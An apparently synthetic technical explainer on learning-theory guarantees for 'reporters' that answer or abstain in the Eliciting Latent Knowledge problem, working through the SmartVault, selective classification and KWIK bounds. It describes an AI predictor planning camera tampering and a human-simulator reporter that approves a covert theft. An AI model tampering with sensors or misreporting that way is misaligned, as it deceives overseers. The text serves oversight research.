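# Reporters that answer truthfully or abstain: what learning theory can guarantee

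## What a reporter is and why it might be allowed to abstain

A reporter is a model trained to answer questions about what another AI system, the predictor, represents about the world. The predictor can hold information in its internal state that never appears in its output, and the reporter turns this information into plain answers. An abstaining reporter can also output "I don't know", written ⊥. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved that, under stated conditions, a learner that can abstain never answers wrongly, or does so no more often than its user allows. Most of these proofs concern classifiers and other fairly simple learners. Whether their conditions hold for a reporter depends on where its questions come from and who can supply the true answers.

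### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. A building full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works them. Its main component is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions that score best.

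Some sequences of actions score well for a bad reason. They might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. People who see only the footage rate these sequences highly. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage from a camera that no longer showed the room. Adding cameras helps only until some plan fools all of them, and Christiano and colleagues think it dangerous to depend on sensors in a race against one's own security system. They would rather attach a reporter to the predictor's internal computation and ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter to answer such questions honestly.

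The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with scenes that people understand. In these scenes, a weak AI system runs the vault, its plans are simple, and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough for people to notice. People label the scenes, the reporter learns from the labels, and its makers hope it will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

Two very different reporters fit such labels. The direct translator works from the predictor's variables. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into a category people use, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond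 in the room?" as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering | An obviously false picture | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it after covert tampering | The diamond | No | No | **Yes** |

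The two reporters have identical losses on the first three rows, so those labels give no reason to prefer either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if the feedback is perfect.

### What an abstention is worth

The search procedure uses the reporter as a filter and lets a plan go ahead only if the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. "I don't know" therefore blocks a plan just as "no" does, and nobody needs to find out how the tampering would have worked. An unnecessary ⊥ rejects one good plan, whereas a false "yes" lets a theft through.

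How sure a reporter should be before it answers "yes" depends on how much worse a false "yes" is than blocking a good plan. Let *p* be the probability that "yes" is wrong, *L* the loss from a false "yes", and *b* the loss from blocking a good plan. The expected loss is *pL* from answering "yes" and (1 − *p*)*b* from abstaining, so abstaining is better when *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *L*). If losing the diamond is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a good plan, the reporter should abstain when the chance of error exceeds about one in 10,000.

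But blocking a plan does little harm only when another plan is available or doing nothing is safe, and neither may be true when a robber is already at the door. The harms of abstaining and of answering wrongly are also hard to quantify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Few people could put a number on how bad a needless handover or a wrong turn would be. They therefore let the user set an acceptable error rate and look for the classifier that answers as often as possible without exceeding it.

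Current models of this type need some way to abstain. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained such oracles on about a million examples and warned that theirs "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech gave four oracles the activations of models that hint at a secret word but never write it, and asked for the word. The oracles were right on between 17% and 65% of the samples, and the text of an answer did not show whether it was right. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. For example, on two samples from a model whose secret word was "blue", the oracle reported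 100% confidence both times and was wrong once.

Torrielli and colleagues got a better signal by asking the same question twenty times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared. In the same two samples, the frequency was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. So the information needed to abstain sensibly can be available even when the oracle's stated confidence is worthless. The secret-word task is easier to check than the vault, though, because the experimenters know every true answer.

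### Four rules and three labelled scenes

A toy version of the vault is enough to define the theory's terms. Three facts describe each scene: whether the predictor's state represents the diamond as in the room (D), whether the predicted footage shows the diamond (C), and whether the door is shut. A learner has to choose a rule for answering "Is the diamond in the room?" from four candidates, which make up its *hypothesis class*. People label three scenes, and then a fourth arrives without a label.

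| | Scene 1: D yes, C yes, door shut | Scene 2: D no, C no, door open | Scene 3: D no, C no, door shut | New scene: D no, C yes, door shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's label | Yes | No | No | none |
| Rule 1: answer D | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule 2: answer C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rule 3: "yes" if the door is shut | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 4: always "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

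Scene 1 eliminates no rules, scene 2 eliminates rule 4, and scene 3 eliminates rule 3. The *version space* is the set of rules that agree with every label so far, which here are rules 1 and 2. Rule 1 is a tiny direct translator, and rule 2 is a tiny human simulator.

The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which members of the version space give different answers. In the notation of Zhou (2017), in *Selective Prediction*, a set of lecture slides, it is

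DIS(V) = {x : there are h₁, h₂ in V with h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)}.

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight scenes. Rules 1 and 2 differ in the four scenes where D and C differ. A cautious reporter outputs ⊥ in those four scenes and answers in the rest. The new scene, the covert theft, is one of the four, so the reporter abstains on it.

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the reporter answers. It depends on how often each scene comes up, so it need not be one half here. If D and C differ in 60 questions out of 1,000, the cautious reporter has a coverage of 94%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions that it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer and g is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the expected value of g, and selective risk is

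R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If rule 1 is the true rule, the cautious reporter has a selective risk of zero. Rule 2 by itself answers all 1,000 questions and gets 60 wrong, which makes its coverage 100% and its selective risk 6%.

A reporter that answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong has made errors on 1% of all questions, but dividing by its coverage of 50% gives a selective risk of 2%. Without this division, a reporter could improve its score by answering fewer questions, even if the answers it gave were no better.

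The remaining term is *realizability*, the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true rule. If rule 1, the true rule, were missing from the table, scenes 2 and 3 would still eliminate rules 4 and 3, leaving only rule 2 in the version space. With one rule left, the disagreement region would be empty, so the reporter would answer every question. In the new scene, it would wrongly say that the diamond is safe. Abstaining when the candidate rules disagree is therefore guaranteed to prevent wrong answers only if the true rule is among them.

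### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that the reporter never answers wrongly, even when an adversary picks the questions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds the KWIK framework on this guarantee. The environment chooses a true rule from the hypothesis class and then chooses the questions one at a time. The learner answers each question or outputs ⊥. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer must be within a tolerance ε of the truth. The number of abstentions must also stay below a fixed limit, the *KWIK bound*. For some classes, a learner can achieve this by answering only when all hypotheses not yet ruled out agree. The framework allows any sequence of questions, but it requires realizability, meaning that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. It also requires that the learner observe the true answer, or a noisy measurement of it, after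 every ⊥, so someone would have to look in the vault each time the reporter abstained.

A learner that gets all its labels at the start can still avoid every error. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that the labelled examples and the later questions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which the learner need not know. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that the class contains the true rule. Correct labels never eliminate the true rule, so whenever all the rules in the version space give the same answer, that answer is correct. A learner that answers only in those cases is certain to make no errors. The guarantee on coverage is probabilistic, and for a finite class it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner will answer at least a certain share of the questions. As El-Yaniv and Wiener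 point out, refusing every question would also avoid all errors, so the coverage guarantee is the one that takes work to prove.

A builder who cannot assume that the true rule is in the class has to accept some errors and limit their rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv start with a finished classifier and a score that ranks its answers by confidence. They use a labelled sample to set a threshold on the score so that, over the random draw of the sample, the selective risk exceeds a chosen level r* with probability less than δ. For example, a user might ask for at most 2% wrong answers with 99.9% confidence. The argument works for any classifier and any score, although a poor score can leave few answers above the threshold or a risk bound far from the target. It does require that later questions come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the labels in the sample are the truth the user cares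 about.

A user can also reverse this last request. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes fixing a target risk and maximising coverage from fixing a target coverage and minimising risk. For a filter on dangerous plans, the natural choice is to fix the target risk, and coverage then measures how much is lost to abstention.

All three guarantees compare answers with labels. People can label the first three rows of the SmartVault table, and a human simulator would pass any test made from those rows alone.

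### From reliable learning to narrow ELK

El-Yaniv and Wiener trace the option to abstain to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, which dealt with cases where the underlying probabilities are fully known. The demand for a learner that never errs, whatever the probabilities, took its modern form in Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988). Their learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if the program outputs "Yes" only for instances of the concept and "No" only for non-instances. They note that reliability alone is very easy to achieve, because a program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable. They therefore also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of naturally occurring inputs.

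Their running example is the American tax authority's definition of a dependent. A teacher explains the definition piece by piece, and for each piece the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. It relies on a piece only when all the formulas kept for it agree. The resulting program can answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors are all dead, whereas an ordinary learner might misclassify her. Twenty years later, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where the assumption of a fixed distribution fails because an agent's choices determine what data it sees next.

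The idea reached AI alignment in 2016 with *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. They wanted guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and cited KWIK as a precedent. One of their eight topics, inductive ambiguity identification, called for systems that detect when the training data leave the right answer open and then consult a person. They illustrated it with an old parable about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would output ⊥ at the first bright picture of an American tank.

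*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, distinguishes refining one idea from noticing a second. A learner that has settled on brightness might ask its user about meaningless images of medium brightness, hear "not a tank" each time, and end up with a more exact brightness threshold without noticing that "tank" could mean something other than brightness. A commenter on the page doubted that noticing is the hard part, arguing that a moderately capable reasoner could work out that the photographs were ambiguous and that the difficulty would be making it care. Another replied that a system cannot rely on such reasoning while it is still learning what a user is and what the user wants.

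The 2016 agenda also contains a forerunner of the SmartVault, under a different heading. People train a system to put food in a room, and they judge its success with a camera, a scale and a human observer. An object that looks and weighs the same as a sandwich passes all three checks. Taylor and colleagues treat fooled sensors and ambiguous data as separate problems, but they have the same form, since the hypotheses "there is food in the room" and "the sensors register food" are both consistent with the training data. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that KWIK could do little yet for either problem. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules in few dimensions, and realizability was a strong assumption to make about the real world.

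Christiano and colleagues narrowed the problem in a way that suits this theory, by setting aside questions whose right answer would be debatable even to someone who understood everything that had happened. For example, if an AI system assembles a strawberry out of atoms, a reporter need not settle whether the result is really a strawberry. An answer counts as a failure in this narrow version of ELK only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. They argue that narrow ELK may be enough for safety, because in a future that is going well it should never be debatable whether people are alive and healthy.

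The restriction leaves only questions with one right answer, so there is a true rule for a hypothesis class to contain. An abstaining reporter is also not penalized for answering ⊥ on the excluded questions. On the remaining questions, though, avoiding false answers is not enough, because narrow ELK requires that a trained model not give an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. If the predictor plainly represents the theft, "no" is a better answer than "I don't know", and a reporter that abstains there blocks the plan without solving ELK.

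## Never answering wrongly by abstaining whenever hypotheses disagree

In the toy vault, the cautious reporter abstains on the covert theft because rules 1 and 2 disagree about it. If someone then opens the vault and finds the pedestal empty, the reporter can eliminate rule 2 and answer every later question correctly. The KWIK framework of Li and colleagues extends this procedure to other hypothesis classes and lets the questions come in any order. Its main results bound how often a learner has to abstain.

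### The KWIK protocol

The learner and its environment are both given the hypothesis class H (a set of functions from inputs to outputs), the tolerance ε and the acceptable probability of failure δ. The environment secretly chooses a target function h* from H. Each round then has three steps.

1. The environment chooses an input x. It may pick the most awkward input available, given everything that has happened so far.
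2. The learner outputs either a value or ⊥. A value must lie within ε of the true output, y = h*(x), and a single value outside this tolerance makes the whole run a failure.
3. After ⊥, the learner makes an observation z of the true output. After an answer, it observes nothing.

In the noise-free case, z equals y. If y is a probability, z can be a random outcome that is 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise. In a third case, z is y plus random noise with mean zero.

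A run may fail with probability at most δ. The KWIK bound on abstentions, B(ε, δ), is ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H, such as the number of variables. This bound must hold even if h* lies outside H, although the answers may then be wrong. For yes-or-no questions, coded as 1 and 0, any tolerance below 1 means every answer must be exactly right.

The framework combines parts of two older ones. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner studies a batch of labelled examples and then answers new questions from the same source. In the mistake-bound model, which Littlestone introduced in 1987, a learner answers every question from the start and learns from its errors.

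| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Independent draws from one distribution | Any sequence | Any sequence |
| When the learner sees true outputs | At the start | After each mistake | After each ⊥ |
| Wrong answers | A small share, with high probability | Up to a fixed number | None, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Abstentions | None | None | Up to a fixed number |

A mistake-bound learner can make its last mistake at any time. A reporter with a bound of 20 mistakes could answer a million questions correctly and then approve a theft. A KWIK reporter with a bound of 20 would instead ask for at most 20 inspections of the vault.

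The KWIK guarantee is at least as hard to achieve as a mistake bound. Balsubramani (2015) proves this in one line in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. If a KWIK learner abstains at most B times, making it guess instead of abstaining produces a learner that makes at most B mistakes. The reverse conversion can fail badly, as the example of conjunctions will show.

### Memorisation and enumeration

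The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorisation. The learner outputs ⊥ the first time it sees each input, stores the label, and repeats that label whenever the same input appears again. If the labels are noiseless, it never errs and abstains at most |X| times, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. But it can answer only questions it has already seen, so a reporter could satisfy the definition this way and be almost useless.

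Enumeration keeps a version space, which starts as the whole hypothesis class H. If all surviving hypotheses agree on an input, the learner gives their answer, which is correct because noise-free labels never eliminate the true hypothesis. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥, observes the label and eliminates every hypothesis that predicted a different label.

The learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so whatever the true label is, it eliminates at least one of them. Once only one hypothesis remains, there can be no more disagreements. The toy vault has four rules, so the learner abstains at most three times. The four scenes in the table would cause three abstentions, one for each false rule.

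Li and colleagues illustrate enumeration with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who has come in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know who the instigator and the peacemaker are.

With 10 patrons there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so memorisation could take 1,024 abstentions. There are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89. In the following run, the patrons are A to J, C is the instigator and H is the peacemaker.

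| Evening | Present | Hypotheses that predict a fight | Owner's answer | What happens | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 25 of 90 | ⊥ | Fight | 25 |
| 2 | A, B, F | 8 of 25 | ⊥ | No fight | 17 |
| 3 | F, G, H | 0 of 17 | No fight | No fight | 17 |
| 4 | C, F, G | 3 of 17 | ⊥ | Fight | 3 |
| 5 | C, D, I | 2 of 3 | ⊥ | Fight | 2 |
| 6 | C, J | 1 of 2 | ⊥ | Fight | 1 |

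On the first evening, a hypothesis predicts a fight if its instigator is one of the five patrons present and its peacemaker is one of the five absent, so 5 × 5 = 25 hypotheses predict one. The fight eliminates the other 65. On the third evening, 17 hypotheses remain, but none has F, G or H as the instigator, so the owner can answer correctly without yet knowing who starts the fights. After the sixth evening, only one hypothesis is left, and the owner has abstained five times.

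The bound of 89 is safe but too pessimistic. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give a formula for the exact worst case in noise-free yes-or-no problems. Write A(V) for the largest number of abstentions that an environment can force when V is the version space, and V[x, y] for the hypotheses in V that give label y to input x. Then A(V) = 0 if V has one member, and otherwise

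A(V) = 1 + max A(V[x, y]),

where the maximum runs over all inputs x in the disagreement region and both labels y. No deterministic learner that never errs can guarantee fewer abstentions than enumeration, because whenever two surviving hypotheses disagree, either answer might be wrong.

For the bar, the formula gives 53, and an environment can force that many abstentions. With the patrons numbered 1 to 10, patron 1 comes alone, then patrons 1 and 2, and so on up to patrons 1 to 9, and there is never a fight. The owner abstains on all nine evenings. The labels eliminate every hypothesis in which the instigator has a lower number than the peacemaker, which leaves 45. The environment can then eliminate these one at a time. If patron 2 comes alone and there is no fight, this eliminates only "2 starts fights and 1 stops them". If 2 and 3 then come together and there is no fight, this eliminates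 only "3 starts fights and 1 stops them". Continuing until one hypothesis remains brings the number of abstentions in this second stage to 44.

No other sequence forces more abstentions. Until a fight happens, "a starts fights and b stops them" and its reverse can both survive only if a and b have attended exactly the same evenings. Each abstention therefore either separates patrons whose attendance had been identical, which can happen at most nine times among ten people, or eliminates the last surviving hypothesis about at least one of the 45 pairs. Since one hypothesis has to survive, the total is at most 9 + 45 − 1 = 53. A fight leaves at most one hypothesis about each pair and eliminates too many others to raise this maximum.

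### Numerical answers and noisy labels

Enumeration needs a finite class, but some infinite classes have enough structure for a learner to tell when the data determine an answer. Li and colleagues' main example is an agent that repeatedly crosses a network and wants the lowest-cost path. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights [1, 2, 0] that the agent does not know. On its first path, the agent finds that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and an edge with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An edge with features [0, 1, 1] must then cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit these observations. The cost of an edge with features [0, 0, 1] could still be anything, so the learner outputs ⊥ for it.

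An ordinary regression on the same data could return the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit perfectly and give estimated costs of 14, 13 and 14 for the top, middle and bottom paths. An agent that trusted these weights would always take the middle path and never discover that the top path costs 12. The KWIK learner answers only when the new feature vector is a linear combination of those it has already observed. Each ⊥ adds a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors, so the KWIK bound is d.

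Geometry can also limit abstentions. If the answer to each question is the distance from the input to an unknown point in the plane, a learner abstains at most three times. After the learner observes two distances, the unknown point can be in only two places, which are mirror images across the line through the two inputs. Every input on that line is equally far from both places, so the learner can already answer there.

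Noise makes all this more expensive, because a single observation no longer settles anything. The basic case is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The learner outputs ⊥ for the first T tosses, takes the average, and gives this average as its answer from then on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the KWIK bound

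B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 1%, the learner has to abstain 1,060 times. Halving the tolerance quadruples this number.

For linear functions with noise, the bound on abstentions rises from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner fits weights by least squares and answers only where it has enough earlier observations close to the new input and these determine the fit well enough. The simplest kind of reporter is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a predictor's activations. If the probe reads 4,000 activations and the quantity people ask about really is such a sum, it needs at most 4,000 abstentions without noise. With noise and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the bound is around 6 × 10¹⁴, before constants and logarithms. The bound is this large partly because of the adversary. According to Balsubramani, a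 bound of order d/ε², about 400,000 here, is enough if the environment has to fix all its inputs in advance.

Li and colleagues knew of no general way to turn a noise-free KWIK learner into one that tolerates noise. They had no bound for the noisy version of the distance problem.

### Combining learners

KWIK learners can be combined into larger ones. In the bounds below, k is the number of component learners and Bᵢ is the KWIK bound of the i-th.

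| Combination | When it applies | KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|
| Union | The target is in one of k classes, and there is no noise | ΣBᵢ(ε, δ) + k − 1 |
| Noisy union | The target is in one of k classes, and each observation is a random 0 or 1 | ΣBᵢ(ε/4, δ/(k + 1)) + O((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)) |
| Input partition | Each of k kinds of input has its own class | ΣBᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Cross product | Each input and output has k parts, and each part has its own class | ΣBᵢ(ε, δ/k) |

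The union algorithm is enumeration applied to whole classes. It outputs ⊥ if any component abstains or if two components disagree, and then drops every component that gave a wrong answer. The components can abstain at most ΣBᵢ times between them, and disagreements can remove at most k − 1 of them. (The 2008 paper prints the last term as 1 − k, but its proof gives k − 1. With k classes of one hypothesis each, the printed version would be negative.)

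Suppose, for example, that a function is either the distance from an unknown number, |x − c|, or a straight line. The learner abstains on the inputs 2 and 8 and observes the outputs 2 and 4. The only distance function that fits has c = 4, and the only line that fits is x/3 + 4/3. For the input 1, they give 3 and 5/3. A learner for either class alone would now answer, but the two answers differ, so the combined learner abstains again. The true output is 3, which eliminates the line.

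A reporter could use the same construction, with direct translators in one class and human simulators in the other. Even if each component became certain of its own answer, the reporter would abstain wherever the two differed. This would work only if the class of translators contained one that was exactly right and someone could supply the true answer after a disagreement.

With noisy observations, one bad prediction is not enough to eliminate a component. The noisy union algorithm averages two components' predictions if they are close and abstains if they are far apart. It adds up each component's squared errors over these abstentions, and drops the worse component once there have been enough abstentions that the difference in error is unlikely to be due to chance.

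The input-partition algorithm runs a separate learner for each kind of input. The cross-product algorithm runs one for each part of the answer and abstains if any of them does. Both require a failure probability of at most δ/k from each of the k components, so that the total is at most δ. Reinforcement learning uses the input partition heavily. For example, an agent in a world with 100 states and 4 actions can treat every combination of state, action and next state as a separate coin, which gives it 40,000 coins to learn.

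Taylor, the first author of the 2016 agenda, described a similar arrangement in Arbital's *Reliable prediction*. A learner must predict people's answers to binary questions and consults 100 experts, each of which gives a probability. One expert is "efficient" relative to the others, which roughly means they cannot systematically improve on its predictions. If all the experts with a good record so far agree to within ε, the learner outputs one of their predictions. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, sees the person's answer, and rewards or penalizes the experts.

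If the experts gave definite answers and one of them was always right, enumeration would abstain at most 99 times. When they give probabilities instead, the noisy-union bound applies if one expert's probabilities are correct. The bound's first term is zero because the experts have nothing to learn. Its second term is about 92,000, before the constant factor, for a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%.

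The labels in this scheme are people's answers, so the best expert is the one that best predicts what people will say. When a theft is covert, that expert is a human simulator, and the learner can predict people's answers correctly while being wrong about where the diamond is. The guarantee applies to the diamond's actual location only if the person who answers after ⊥ knows where it is.

Taylor warned that KWIK-learnability is hard to prove beyond linear predictors and small groups of experts. The agenda contains a similar warning.

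### Simple classes that need too many abstentions

Part of the reason is that some classes require exponentially many abstentions. Balsubramani's example is the class of rules that output "yes" for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. A mistake-bound learner can answer "no" until it makes its one mistake. A KWIK learner cannot answer "no" to a string it has not seen, because that string might be the exception, so in the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times.

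Monotone conjunctions have the same problem and are closer to what a reporter might have to learn. Suppose the vault has 20 sensors, and the diamond is safe exactly when every sensor in an unknown subset reads "normal". Each subset is a hypothesis, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 hypotheses.

A mistake-bound learner starts by assuming that all 20 sensors matter and says "safe" only if they all read "normal". If it says "not safe" and the diamond turns out to be safe, it drops every sensor that did not read "normal". Each mistake removes at least one sensor, so there are at most 20 mistakes. Li and colleagues give n + 1 as the bound for conjunctions of n variables, and warn that the number of abstentions a KWIK learner needs may grow at least as fast as 2ⁿᐟ².

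A direct argument gives an even larger number. Suppose that all 20 sensors matter, and that the environment first presents the pattern in which no sensor reads "normal", then the patterns in which one does, then two, and so on. The diamond is unsafe in every pattern except the last, in which all sensors read "normal". For each unsafe pattern, consider the hypothesis that only the sensors now reading "normal" matter. It predicts "safe", and no earlier label has eliminated it, because in every earlier pattern at least one of these sensors did not read "normal". The true hypothesis predicts "not safe", so the learner has to abstain. It therefore abstains 1,048,575 times, which is exactly |H| − 1.

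A "no" label affects the two learners differently. It shows only that at least one relevant sensor was not reading "normal", and in the worst case it eliminates a single hypothesis. The mistake-bound learner also gains little from the label, but it made no mistake because it had guessed "no".

For a filter on plans, the mistake-bound learner's advantage is even larger than the counts alone indicate, because its only mistakes are calling safe plans dangerous. Each mistake blocks a good plan, as ⊥ would have done, so twenty of them are clearly better than a million abstentions. The KWIK definition counts every wrong answer as a failure, even one that does no more harm than abstaining. The mistake-bound learner still needs somebody to discover that a plan it rejected would have been safe.

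With an infinite class, the number of abstentions may have no limit. For example, a reporter might read a single number and say "yes" if it is at or below some unknown cutoff. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that with n possible cutoffs, a learner that never errs needs n − 1 abstentions in the worst case. If the cutoff can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the environment can always choose a number between the highest known "yes" and the lowest known "no", and the learner will abstain forever. A learner that guessed could also be wrong every time, so the difficulty comes from the environment's freedom to choose the questions.

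Recent work on abstention limits that freedom. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting in which some inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary can insert any number of others without telling the learner which they are. The learner may make some mistakes, and its abstentions count against it only on inputs from the distribution. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places models that limit both mistakes and abstentions between the mistake-bound model and KWIK.

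The results in this setting depend on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For cutoffs, *d* is 1. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any class with a finite VC dimension, a learner that doesn't know the distribution can keep mistakes and abstentions to a vanishing share of all questions if the adversary plans its insertions in advance. If the adversary adapts to the learner, the proof needs a further condition on the class. For a learner that knows the distribution, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) achieves the best possible rate, which is of order *d* log *T* for *T* questions. With a single cutoff and a million questions, *d* log *T* is about 14.

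*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes the idea behind several of these algorithms. The learner answers only if a wrong answer would be certain to shrink the version space in a useful way, and otherwise abstains. This keeps the number of mistakes low, but a reporter built this way could still make mistakes. The algorithms can also be very slow. Computing the quantity that guides the *d* log *T* learner typically takes time exponential in *d*, and it is not known whether efficient algorithms exist.

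In 2008, Li and colleagues asked for a "dimension" that would show how many abstentions a class needs. Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula provides one for noise-free yes-or-no questions. The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy, is a related measure for numerical functions. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) describes it informally as the length of the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points that a learner must observe before it can estimate the function everywhere else.

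### When the class does not contain the truth

If the true rule is not in the hypothesis class, a KWIK learner's answers may be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that enumeration can sometimes detect that the rule is missing. If the learner observes an output that no surviving hypothesis predicted, it eliminates them all, so the true rule must lie outside the class.

For yes-or-no questions, this alarm can never go off. The learner sees a label only after it outputs ⊥, and it outputs ⊥ only if some surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and others predict "no", so some of them survive whichever label arrives. Suppose the bar has a second instigator, D. All six evenings in the table would have gone as before, because D came only on evenings when C was there too. The owner would again conclude that C starts the fights and H stops them. If D then came alone, the owner would confidently predict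 a quiet evening. Under the KWIK protocol, the owner would observe nothing after this answer and would keep making the same mistake.

For numerical answers, Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the assumption that the true function g lies in H. As *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) summarises their model, the learner observes g(x) plus noise and knows a number Δ such that some hypothesis in H is within Δ of g. It must still answer accurately after a finite number of abstentions, but the definition allows for the error that no hypothesis in H can avoid.

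They show that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower than under the standard definition, even for simple problems. With linear functions, for example, approximation error can lead to more abstentions. Suppose a learner has observed the outputs for the inputs [1, 0] and [1, 0.01], and the next input is [0, 1]. This is 100 times the difference between the first two, so under the standard definition the learner can work out the output. But if each true output may differ from the best linear function by Δ, multiplying by 100 can turn the first two errors into an error of 200Δ, and the new output can differ by another Δ. The learner may therefore have to abstain on an input that is a linear combination of earlier ones, and the argument that limited it to *d* abstentions no longer holds.

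A small error in a predicted cost may do an agent little harm, but a yes-or-no answer cannot be slightly wrong, so a reporter needs a different way to measure how far its hypothesis class is from the truth. Zhang and Chaudhuri use the number of exceptions, assuming that some hypothesis in the class gives the right label on all but at most *l* inputs. They let the learner see the label after every round.

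Even when *l* = 1, a learner that may never err can be forced to abstain without limit. Suppose the class contains only the rule "always yes", which is right except possibly on one of infinitely many inputs. Each new input might be the exception, so the learner must abstain on every new input until the exception appears, which can take arbitrarily long. More generally, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a learner allowed fewer than *l* mistakes can be forced to abstain any number of times, even with a class of one rule. Choosing answers at random does not help.

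Another response is to stop guaranteeing that every answer is correct. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the case in which a wrong answer has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. If both losses are finite, a learner can aim for low regret, meaning a total loss not much higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class. The class need not contain the true rule, but if its best reporter approves some thefts, a learner with low regret may approve them too.

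Zhang and Chaudhuri keep a fixed limit on mistakes instead. They show that for a finite class with at most *l* exceptions, the number of abstentions becomes finite again once the learner may make *l* mistakes.

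## Allowing a few mistakes to reduce the number of abstentions

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, introduced a fixed limit on mistakes. Their learner faces any sequence of yes-or-no questions, may answer at most *k* wrongly, and tries to abstain as rarely as possible. The class contains the true rule, and the labels have no noise.

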